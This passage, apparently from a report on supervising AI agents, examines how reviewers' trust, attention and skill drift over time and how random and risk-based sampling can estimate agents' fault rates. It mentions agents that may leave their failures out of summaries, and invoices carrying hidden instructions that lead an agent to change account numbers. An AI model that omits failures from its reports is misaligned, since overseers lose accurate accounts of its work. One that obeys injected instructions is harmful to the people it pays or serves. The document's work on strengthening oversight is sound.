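Spending more time reading summaries will never uncover the faults they leave out. These may also be the worst faults, if agents tend to omit their failures. To estimate how much is missing, reviewers have to compare some of the summaries with the raw record of the agent's actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They also suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted, and checking whether it reports the problem.

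### Labels that make readers more sceptical

People doubt some fluent writing, and they doubt it more when they think AI wrote it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or written by a person. Labelling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much.

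Other experiments with AI labels have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated images, and another, on health information, in which they had no significant overall effect. In their own experiment, true summaries scored higher with an AI label (6.70) than without one (5.78). The topics differed here too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the label's effect.

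A label can also lower trust without making people check more. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which warnings about AI mistakes reduced people's general trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. In a study by Hazra and colleagues, participants who were told that an abstract came from AI edited it no more than those who weren't told. Reviewers accepted 77% of the abstracts from the informed group and 71% from the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

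A general label does not help an office reviewer identify which outputs are wrong. All 10,000 of the organisation's daily outputs come from AI, so they would all carry the same label. If the label made reviewers equally suspicious of every output, they would raise more flags but be no better at telling a faulty invoice from a sound one.

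## How a clean record builds untested trust

Reviewers who have read good letters from an agent for months tend to expect the next one to be good too. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. Reliance is a behavior, such as sending a letter unread. Trust doesn't fully determine reliance, since a reviewer who distrusts an agent may still be too busy to check its work.

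Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (how well the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A reviewer might trust an invoicing agent because last month's invoices were right, because it looks up every rate in the contract, or because the vendor sells it for invoicing. A clean record is evidence only of performance, and trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile.

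Some people trust an AI system before it has much of a record. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that helps with literature reviews, and 22 then rated their trust in its unchecked summaries as high.

### How trust rises and falls

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rate their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Yang, Schemanske and Searle described that experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) and measured the same pattern in more detail. Their 75 participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 rounds.

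Correct advice raised trust by one to two points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by about four or five, so one failure cancelled the gain from roughly three successes. Among participants who started with the right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if wrong advice talked them out of it, but by only 3.7 if they ignored the advice. People partly forgive an error that does no harm. This is a problem for auditing, because a reviewer who catches a fault usually prevents the harm and so may lose less trust.

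By the end, trust averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time, and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time. People learned which aids were better, at least when a screen showed them after every choice whether they had been right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) similarly found that trust grew as people saw accurate results and dropped after the AI misled them.

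Trust often recovers more slowly than it would if three good answers made up for a bad one. Lee and See report that it may not fully recover even after a machine becomes more reliable, perhaps because people who have taken over by hand no longer see the machine working. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions.

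The loss of trust can be narrow, though. In that study, people lost trust in the AI's answers to the type of question it had got wrong, and Lee and See describe plant operators who lost trust in a faulty controller but not in similar ones beside it. This is sensible up to a point, but an invoice reviewer who catches several wrong discounts may then check discounts carefully for weeks and pay no more attention to account numbers than before.

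### The faults nobody caught

An office reviewer has no screen that reveals the right answer. If the reviewer misses a wrong account number, the invoice looks like one more success, and trust goes up when it should have gone down. Leaving false alarms aside,

observed fault rate = true fault rate × detection rate

Suppose the detection rate in the running example has sunk to 10%. The five reviewers still read 600 outputs a day. Each output has a 1% chance of being faulty and the reviewers catch a tenth of the faults, so the probability that they find nothing all day is

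(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^600 ≈ 0.55

More than half of their days look perfect. If they caught 70% of the faults, they would have a perfect day about once every 68 working days.

Now suppose a manager wants to learn the fault rate from this record and starts with no opinion, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(1,1). After reviewers have found k faults in n outputs, the manager's average estimate is

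estimated fault rate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After one clean day, the manager would estimate the rate at 1/602, or about 0.17%, when the true rate is 1%. The manager would also put the chance that the rate is 1% or higher at only about 1 in 400.

More data makes this worse, because the manager becomes more certain of an estimate that is a tenth of the true fault rate. Over 20 working days, the reviewers read 12,000 outputs and find about 12 faults, which gives an estimate of 0.11%. As the record grows, the estimate settles on 0.1%, the product of the fault rate and the detection rate.

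The manager's arithmetic is correct, but he or she has counted "no fault found" as "no fault". Dividing the observed fault rate by the detection rate, the share of faults that reviewers catch, would correct the estimate, but the manager can't work out the detection rate from the record. If 1% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch a tenth of the faults, the record will be the same, on average, as if 0.1% were faulty and reviewers caught them all. To tell the two cases apart, the organisation needs evidence from outside the ordinary review, such as customer complaints or planted errors.

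Some faults also appear too late to be counted in the record. In a study described in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), teams that adopted the coding tool Cursor worked faster for about two months before returning to their old pace, while warnings and needless complexity kept building up in their code. Another study, summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), found that developers accepted 82% of an assistant's suggestions, but retention in the final code was only 52%. Developers may drop code for many reasons, but a record of acceptances would not show any of them.

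### When a good record leads to less checking

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People may monitor a machine less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing even if the machine occasionally fails. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

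A simple model shows how far such a loop might go. It is an illustration, with costs chosen for convenience. Suppose a reviewer reads each output until another minute would cost more than it is expected to save. The reviewer costs €40 an hour, a missed fault costs €620, and detection improves with reading time along the same curve as in the earlier example of skimming. The best detection rate to aim for is then

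detection rate = 1 − 0.2%/believed fault rate

(The 0.2% is €1.24, the cost of τ minutes of reading, divided by €620.) A reviewer who believes that 1% of outputs are faulty reads each one for three minutes and catches 80% of the faults. Let the reviewer start with the correct fault rate and then, each month, take the share of faulty outputs found in the previous month as the new estimate:

| Month | Detection rate if 1% are faulty | Detection rate if 0.7% are faulty |
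|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 52% |
| 4 | 73% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 37% |
| 6 | 72% | 23% |
| 7 | 72% | 0% |

At a fault rate of 1%, the loop does little damage. The share of faults the reviewer catches falls to about 72% and stays there, because the reviewer still finds enough faults to justify the effort. At 0.7%, each month's record justifies less reading than the last, and the reviewer stops reading in the seventh month. A reviewer who knew the true fault rate would have kept catching 71% of the faults.

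In this model the tipping point is a true fault rate of 0.8%, so a modest improvement in the agents can end checking that was still worth doing. A bad month can do the same even at a 1% fault rate. If staff shortages push detection below about 28%, the reviewer will respond to that month's record by checking less the next month instead of returning to normal.

Real reviewers don't solve equations, and complaints about missed faults would raise their estimates again. The weakest assumption may be that people check less as they come to trust more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that nobody has directly tested this for everyday chatbot use, where checking a fact is quick and may just be a habit. What people say about their trust in machines can also be a poor guide to how closely they will watch one. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency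 questionnaire caught 53.4% of a steady system's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how people's supervision of its programming agent changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

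Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions are a sign that experienced users are watching the agent as it runs.

A more worrying explanation is that users have approval fatigue and have stopped checking. Automatic approval would rise in the same way whether users turned off prompts because they were tired of them or because they had found a better way to supervise.

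Some of the increase in interruptions follows automatically from the change in settings, because a user without prompts has to interrupt in order to object. But suppose users interrupted at one fixed rate in sessions with prompts and at another in auto-approved sessions. Those rates would have to be about 1% and 21% for the shift toward auto-approved sessions alone to raise the average from 5% to 9%. That gap is implausibly wide, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too.

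Users may interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with catching faults. Only 32% of the interruptions Anthropic classified supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had the help they needed. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more input from them, and that new users start with manual approval by default.

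The figures don't follow the same people over time. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to grant autonomy from the start.

A separate figure in the study points the other way. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often, 3.3 times per session instead of 5.4, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress as well. Both interpretations may be right, since the measures and the people differ, but it means that the number of interventions can't tell good supervision from bad. One needs to know how many faults there were to stop:

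| What to measure as users gain experience | If supervision has improved | If scrutiny has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known harmful actions that users stop | Rises or holds steady | Falls |
| Time between a harmful action and the interruption | Shrinks | Grows |
| Share of interruptions that correct a real fault | Rises | Falls |
| Faults that come to light after the session | Fewer | More |

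These comparisons would have to follow the same users on tasks of similar difficulty. The same company's planted-command experiment measured something close to the first row, but it covered approval prompts and tested each person only once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who grant more autonomy are more careful with the actions they do approve. Later usage figures may not help much, because Anthropic has made its automatic classifier the default on most plans, so its use is weaker evidence of trust than if users had chosen it themselves.

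### Following reviewers for months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 reviewers over seven months as they judged AI agents' code changes in public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on the code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

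General leniency doesn't explain this, because the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the best explanation, since reviewers whose trust had only caught up with the evidence would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

That argument relies heavily on comment counts to measure how carefully reviewers inspect code, but an equally careful reader would leave fewer comments on better code. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but that would happen without any loss of care if approvals usually come with fewer comments than objections do. They had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The study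 establishes that approval rose with experience, but not whether the reviewers were right to approve more. Even late in the period, reviewers approved well under half of what they reviewed.

Clinicians using an AI scribe, which drafts notes from the conversation with the patient, showed no such drift. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, studied 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider. Among notes that clinicians edited, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds in their first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes left unedited barely changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%.

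A doctor can polish a note's wording and still overlook a wrong dose, so edits don't prove that the doctor checked the note. Clinicians may also have discarded some unedited notes or corrected them later in another system, and employees of the scribe's vendor took part in the study. Still, if growing trust always reduced effort, 18 months of data should have shown some sign of it. Working conditions may explain why they didn't. The software enforces a review period before a note can enter the patient's record, and managers can see how often clinicians edit. Clinicians can also compare the draft with their memory of the visit, whereas a reviewer of invoices has to find the contract.

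With experience, people can also learn a system's flaws and still trust it. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for a long time. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), their trust grew although they recognised the system's imperfections, and that trust depended on transparency and consistency as well as results. In experiments for a thesis at LMU Munich, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people relied too much on AI recommendations, especially after repeated interactions and when the decisions were hard.

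### When the record stops applying

Even an accurate record describes a particular system doing particular work, and a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows such changes over time. Trust responds slowly to change, and so does a running average. Suppose a new model doubles the fault rate from 1% to 2%, and reviewers still catch only 10% of faults, so they now find faults in 0.2% of outputs instead of 0.1%. A manager who adds the next 20 working days to the previous 20 will estimate a rate of about 0.15%, which looks like a minor fluctuation. Starting a new record for each version would reveal the doubling sooner, though it would still show only a tenth of the actual fault rate.

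The fault rate can rise without any change to the model if the work gets harder. In the earlier example, 0.5% of routine outputs and 5.5% of unusual ones were faulty, and one output in ten was unusual. If the organisation is pleased with its agents and gives them more of these harder cases, until they make up three in ten, the overall fault rate doubles to 2%. This kind of change is likely, because a good record on easy work is often the reason for handing over harder work.

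People can also find it harder to judge answers to harder problems. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Participants answered a simple percentage question correctly 95.2% of the time, but the hardest maths problem only 47.8% of the time. On that problem, their belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Each round had only 21 to 36 participants, and the group changed between rounds, so the survey is weak evidence about how individuals develop. Still, the drop in accuracy suggests that an assistant's record on simple questions may be a poor guide to its performance on hard ones.

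A clean record is an even weaker guide to how an agent will handle a deliberate attack. If an agent has correctly processed 50,000 invoices, all from suppliers who wanted it to succeed, that record provides almost no information about how it would handle an invoice with hidden instructions to change the account number. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it, so the fault rate on those invoices could be close to 100%. A patient attacker might send honest invoices for months first, so that both the agent and the supplier have spotless records when the false invoice arrives.

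## How checkers lose the skill to check

Even an alert reviewer who takes nothing on trust has to know what a correct invoice looks like. People mostly learn this by preparing invoices, which is the work the organisation has given to its agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in process plants and aircraft, where automatic controls did the routine work and a person stood by to take over.

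Taking over from a machine requires physical skill and enough knowledge of the process to work out what has gone wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely need it. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a beginner again. The machine also tends to need help when something unusual is happening, so the operator has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

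People who once had the skill to check can lose it. Automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills later generations would lack, so newcomers may never acquire it. Even a skilled person may not know the particular work, such as what a plant has been doing for the past hour or why a program contains an odd workaround.

A reviewer who has become worse at telling good work from bad misses more faults and also sends back more sound outputs, whereas an inattentive reviewer flags fewer outputs of both kinds. Suppose the sensitivity of the reviewers in the running example falls from 2.17 to 1.5 while their criterion stays the same. They would catch about 58% of the faults they read instead of 70%, and they would flag 9.5% of sound outputs instead of 5%.

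### Skill that fades

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to point out suspicious growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, whether an examination used the software depended on its date, so doctors still did some without it.

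The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In about three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate.

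This was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

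With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. But in pooled results from 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points, so a lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Loss of skill could also have reduced the doctors' later detection rates, both with and without the software.

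Lack of practice is an odd explanation, because the doctors still did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations as before and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. If the decline was real, it looks more like reduced effort than forgotten skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The study was prospective but not randomised, and it counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas.

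| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian results are consistent with a modest lasting decline among experienced doctors, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

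According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' hand skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is a concern for reviewers of AI output because their job is almost entirely diagnosis.

The evidence that programmers are losing skills is mostly self-reported. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were declining. One cared less about coding itself than about losing the ability to supervise AI safely, a difficulty the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Others were unconcerned, including an engineer who admitted to getting worse at the job but thought the lost skills were no longer needed and could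 return if necessary.

These accounts show what engineers worry about, but nobody tested their skills. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, and the survey was not anonymous. People can also misjudge how AI affects their work. Anthropic cites research by the nonprofit METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

### Skill never acquired

The evidence is better for people learning something new, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, to 52 programmers who had never used it. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

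The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale than the group that worked by hand. If scores follow a normal curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who worked by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which are the closest to a reviewer's job, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

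The AI users' scores varied widely with how they used the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
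| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports an average score of 67% without AI, so people who asked AI only about concepts did about as well as those who didn't use it. But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The groups were also tiny. Participants took the quiz straight after at most 35 minutes of work, so the trial can't show whether a gap would persist over months on the job.

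Other randomised experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks including maths and reading. Those who had used AI did worse when they later worked alone, and gave up more often. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had asked for finished text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

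An assistant can evidently teach, but an agent delivers finished work by default, and a junior reviewer can approve it without asking anything. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they studied, because people using the chat at least had to think about what to ask. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) report that they now learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially.

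### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Operators who were about to take over a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge used this to explain why someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system is at a disadvantage. They may know how the plant works in general but not what it has just done.

A programmer has the same problem with code that an agent wrote. One engineer at Anthropic said that debugging by hand means reading a lot of code unrelated to the bug, which builds a picture of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer never builds that picture. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that knowing their code deeply helped them fix problems in live products faster.

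There is less experimental evidence. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded about 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI. The ChatGPT group also retained less. But students can feel that code is theirs without understanding it, and a short student exercise is very different from a product that a team maintains for years.

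A reviewer can recover this kind of knowledge by reading the background, but that takes time. Suppose the clerks who once wrote the invoices remembered which customers had special discounts, but today's reviewers have to look them up. If that adds two minutes to each check, the five reviewers can read 360 outputs a day instead of 600. Even if their detection rate stays at 70%, they would catch about 2.5 faults a day instead of 4.2.

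### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine user judges a page, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan in progress and authorise its actions. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and that reports of weakened thinking are already accumulating, along with brain measurements consistent with them.

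The brain measurements are the weakest part of the reply. For "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. In a 2026 comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues point out that it had 54 participants, 18 in each group, and only 18 in its final session. They calculate that it needed about 159. That figure assumes a strict standard, a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but 18 people per group is still very few for so many comparisons.

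Stanković and colleagues also object that weaker connections between brain areas could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. The participants were writing essays, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone became worse at finding errors.

The evidence of fading skill is slim, as the objection says. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets the Polish study, the findings from aviation and some small or correlational results against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies. Some skills also stop mattering. An engineer at Anthropic recalled that most programmers lost a deep understanding of computer memory when newer languages began handling it for them. They no longer needed that understanding because nobody relied on them to check the memory handling line by line. But an organisation that relies on people to catch its agents'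 mistakes still needs them to have the skill to do so.

The comparison with search engines also assumes that people find out when they have trusted too much. Someone who follows a bad search result to a closed restaurant learns at once, but reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback, so they could adapt to agents by checking less. This lack of feedback is a better reason for concern than the brain study, and it doesn't depend on AI making anyone think less clearly in general.

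### Practising without the machine

The remedies researchers have tested mostly protect learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school maths experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to support their own work largely prevented the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners got feedback meant to help them decide when to hand work to an AI assistant. They later scored about as well without AI as people who had never used it.

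The usual proposal for people who already have the skill is regular unaided practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Since unknown faults can't be simulated, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills. None of these sources measures whether such practice keeps reviewers good at catching AI errors.

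The Polish centres provide the closest test of whether practice without AI preserves skill. Their doctors kept working without AI on some days, but detection still fell. If reduced effort caused the fall, more practice of the same kind might not help much.

Practice also takes time away from checking. If the organisation's five reviewers each spent half an hour of a six-hour day preparing invoices by hand, together they would read 550 outputs instead of 600. At a detection rate of 70%, they would catch 3.9 faults a day. Without the practice, they would catch as many at a rate of 64%, so practising increases the number of faults caught only if their detection rate would otherwise fall below 64%.

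People may not practise unaided if AI is available. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An organisation might do better to switch its agents off during practice, as the Polish centres' software did automatically.

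## What a sample of outputs can show

The organisation's five reviewers read 600 of its 10,000 daily outputs, too few to catch most of the faults. But if they choose the 600 at random, they can estimate how many faults there are in all 10,000.

Without random selection, the checked outputs establish very little about the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what the checks prove by themselves. If reviewers read 600 of a day's 10,000 outputs and find six faults, the day's total could be anywhere from 6 to 9,406, because the 9,400 unread outputs could all be sound or all be faulty. Random selection makes these extremes very unlikely, because the outputs that reviewers read then tend to resemble the ones they don't.

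### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose a share p of outputs is faulty, and a reviewer who never misses a fault checks n of them at random. The chance that all n turn out to be sound is (1 − p)^n. To find the fault rate at which a clean sample becomes implausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n checks find no faults, we can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate a sample of that size would have no faults less than one time in 20. If 600 checks find no faults, the limit is 0.5%.

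Real reviewers miss things. If they catch a share H of the faults they read, each check has a chance of pH of revealing a fault, and the same steps give

p ≈ 3/(n × H)

If reviewers catch half of the faults, 600 checks that find none put the fault rate below 1%. That upper limit rises to 5%, five times the organisation's actual rate, if reviewers catch only a tenth. The share of faults that reviewers catch can't be worked out from the sample itself, so it has to be measured separately, for example with planted errors.

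The 95% figure also applies only to a sample chosen in advance. If 1% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch half of the faults, they will find no faults on about one day in 20, just by chance. A manager who waits for such a day and reports it has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 working days.

When reviewers do find faults, a larger number replaces the 3: about 4.7 for one fault, 6.3 for two and 9.2 for four. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in the software that runs AI models, contains a real check of the same size as the organisation's daily sample. Two people independently read 600 records that an initial filter had excluded, and found four that it should have kept. That is an error rate of 0.67%, but the 95% upper limit is 1.47%, more than twice as high. (Dividing 9.2 by 600 gives 1.53%. The study's limit is slightly lower because the sample came from a finite collection.)

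### Faults too rare to sample

Sampling takes much longer for severe faults, because an organisation may want to keep them below one in 10,000 outputs. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes 30,000 checks that find no severe faults, or 50 days of the team's work, if reviewers catch every such fault. Reviewers who catch half of them would need 100 days.

At a rate of one in 10,000, the agents would make one severe fault a day, or about 50 during the 50-day audit. Only about three of those would be in outputs that anyone read. The agents would have to stay the same throughout the audit. To establish a limit of one in a million, the team would have to read for about 20 years.

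Some severe faults can happen only in a small, recognisable group of outputs. If 200 outputs a day change a customer's bank account number, the reviewers can read all of them and still have time for 400 others.

### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can catch many more faults if they choose outputs by risk. In the earlier example, 9,000 routine outputs contain 45 faults and 1,000 unusual ones contain 55. Auditors call such groups strata. The table shows the results of different ways of dividing the reviewers' 600 daily checks between the two strata. The last column gives the typical error in one day's estimate of the overall fault rate, assuming the reviewers catch every fault in the outputs they check.

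| Routine outputs read | Unusual outputs read | Faults among them | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 60 | 6 | 0.40 points |
| 440 | 160 | 11 | 0.35 points |
| 100 | 500 | 28 | 0.64 points |
| 0 | 600 | 33 | No estimate possible |

Reviewers who read only unusual outputs see more than five times as many faults as they would in a proportional sample. At a detection rate of 70%, they would catch about 23 faults a day instead of four, a larger gain than any improvement in their skill or attention could achieve.

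Plenty of faults would still get through. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the fault rate among the outputs that nobody reads:

fault rate among unread outputs = overall fault rate × (1 − share of faults selected)/(1 − coverage)

If reviewers select outputs at random, 1% of the unread outputs are faulty. If they read 600 unusual outputs instead, the share is 1% × 0.67/0.94, or about 0.71%. Even this very good selection leaves 67 faults among the 9,400 unread outputs.

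Someone also has to recognise the risky outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed drafts containing known errors. When the model could look up only one line, it chose the faulty one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. That is a useful gain, but the model still checked the wrong line about two times in three. When told the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and switched near the point where checking became worthwhile. That is close to sensible for a single review, but an organisation that follows the same rule stops collecting evidence as soon as it thinks faults are rare.

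### Why some checks must stay random

If nobody reads routine outputs, their fault rate could rise from 0.5% to 3% and the audit would not show it. Rules for spotting risk are based on known faults, so they are weakest against new kinds of fault. People can also exploit these rules. A dishonest supplier who learns that reviewers read only invoices above €1,000 can send false ones for €950.

The remedy is to keep taking a random sample from whatever the risk rule leaves out. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that such a sample puts an upper limit on what a filter has missed, if the reviewers make no mistakes and the rule was final before anyone saw the results. The second condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a manager finds wrong discounts in the random sample and rewrites the rule to catch them. The manager then has to draw a new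 sample to show that the new rule works.

An audit that favours risky outputs will find too many faults to represent the whole, but a simple correction fixes this. Suppose that over 20 days the reviewers read 2,000 routine outputs with 10 faults and 10,000 unusual ones with 550. The raw fault rate is 560 in 12,000, or 4.7%. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

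which is the true rate. The correction works for any selection rule that gives every output a known chance of being read, so long as that chance is never zero. If reviewers catch a different share of the faults in each group, the manager should also divide each group's rate by its own detection rate before weighting.

The sorting into groups doesn't need to be very accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by its stated confidence. Models in the study were often badly overconfident, but their more confident answers were still generally more accurate. The researchers then repeatedly drew samples from answers whose correctness they already knew. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when larger groups got more, and 2.41 with the theoretically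 best division. An organisation that wants a good estimate can therefore start with checks in proportion to group size, and move some to the risky groups if it also wants to catch more faults.

### What to do after finding a fault

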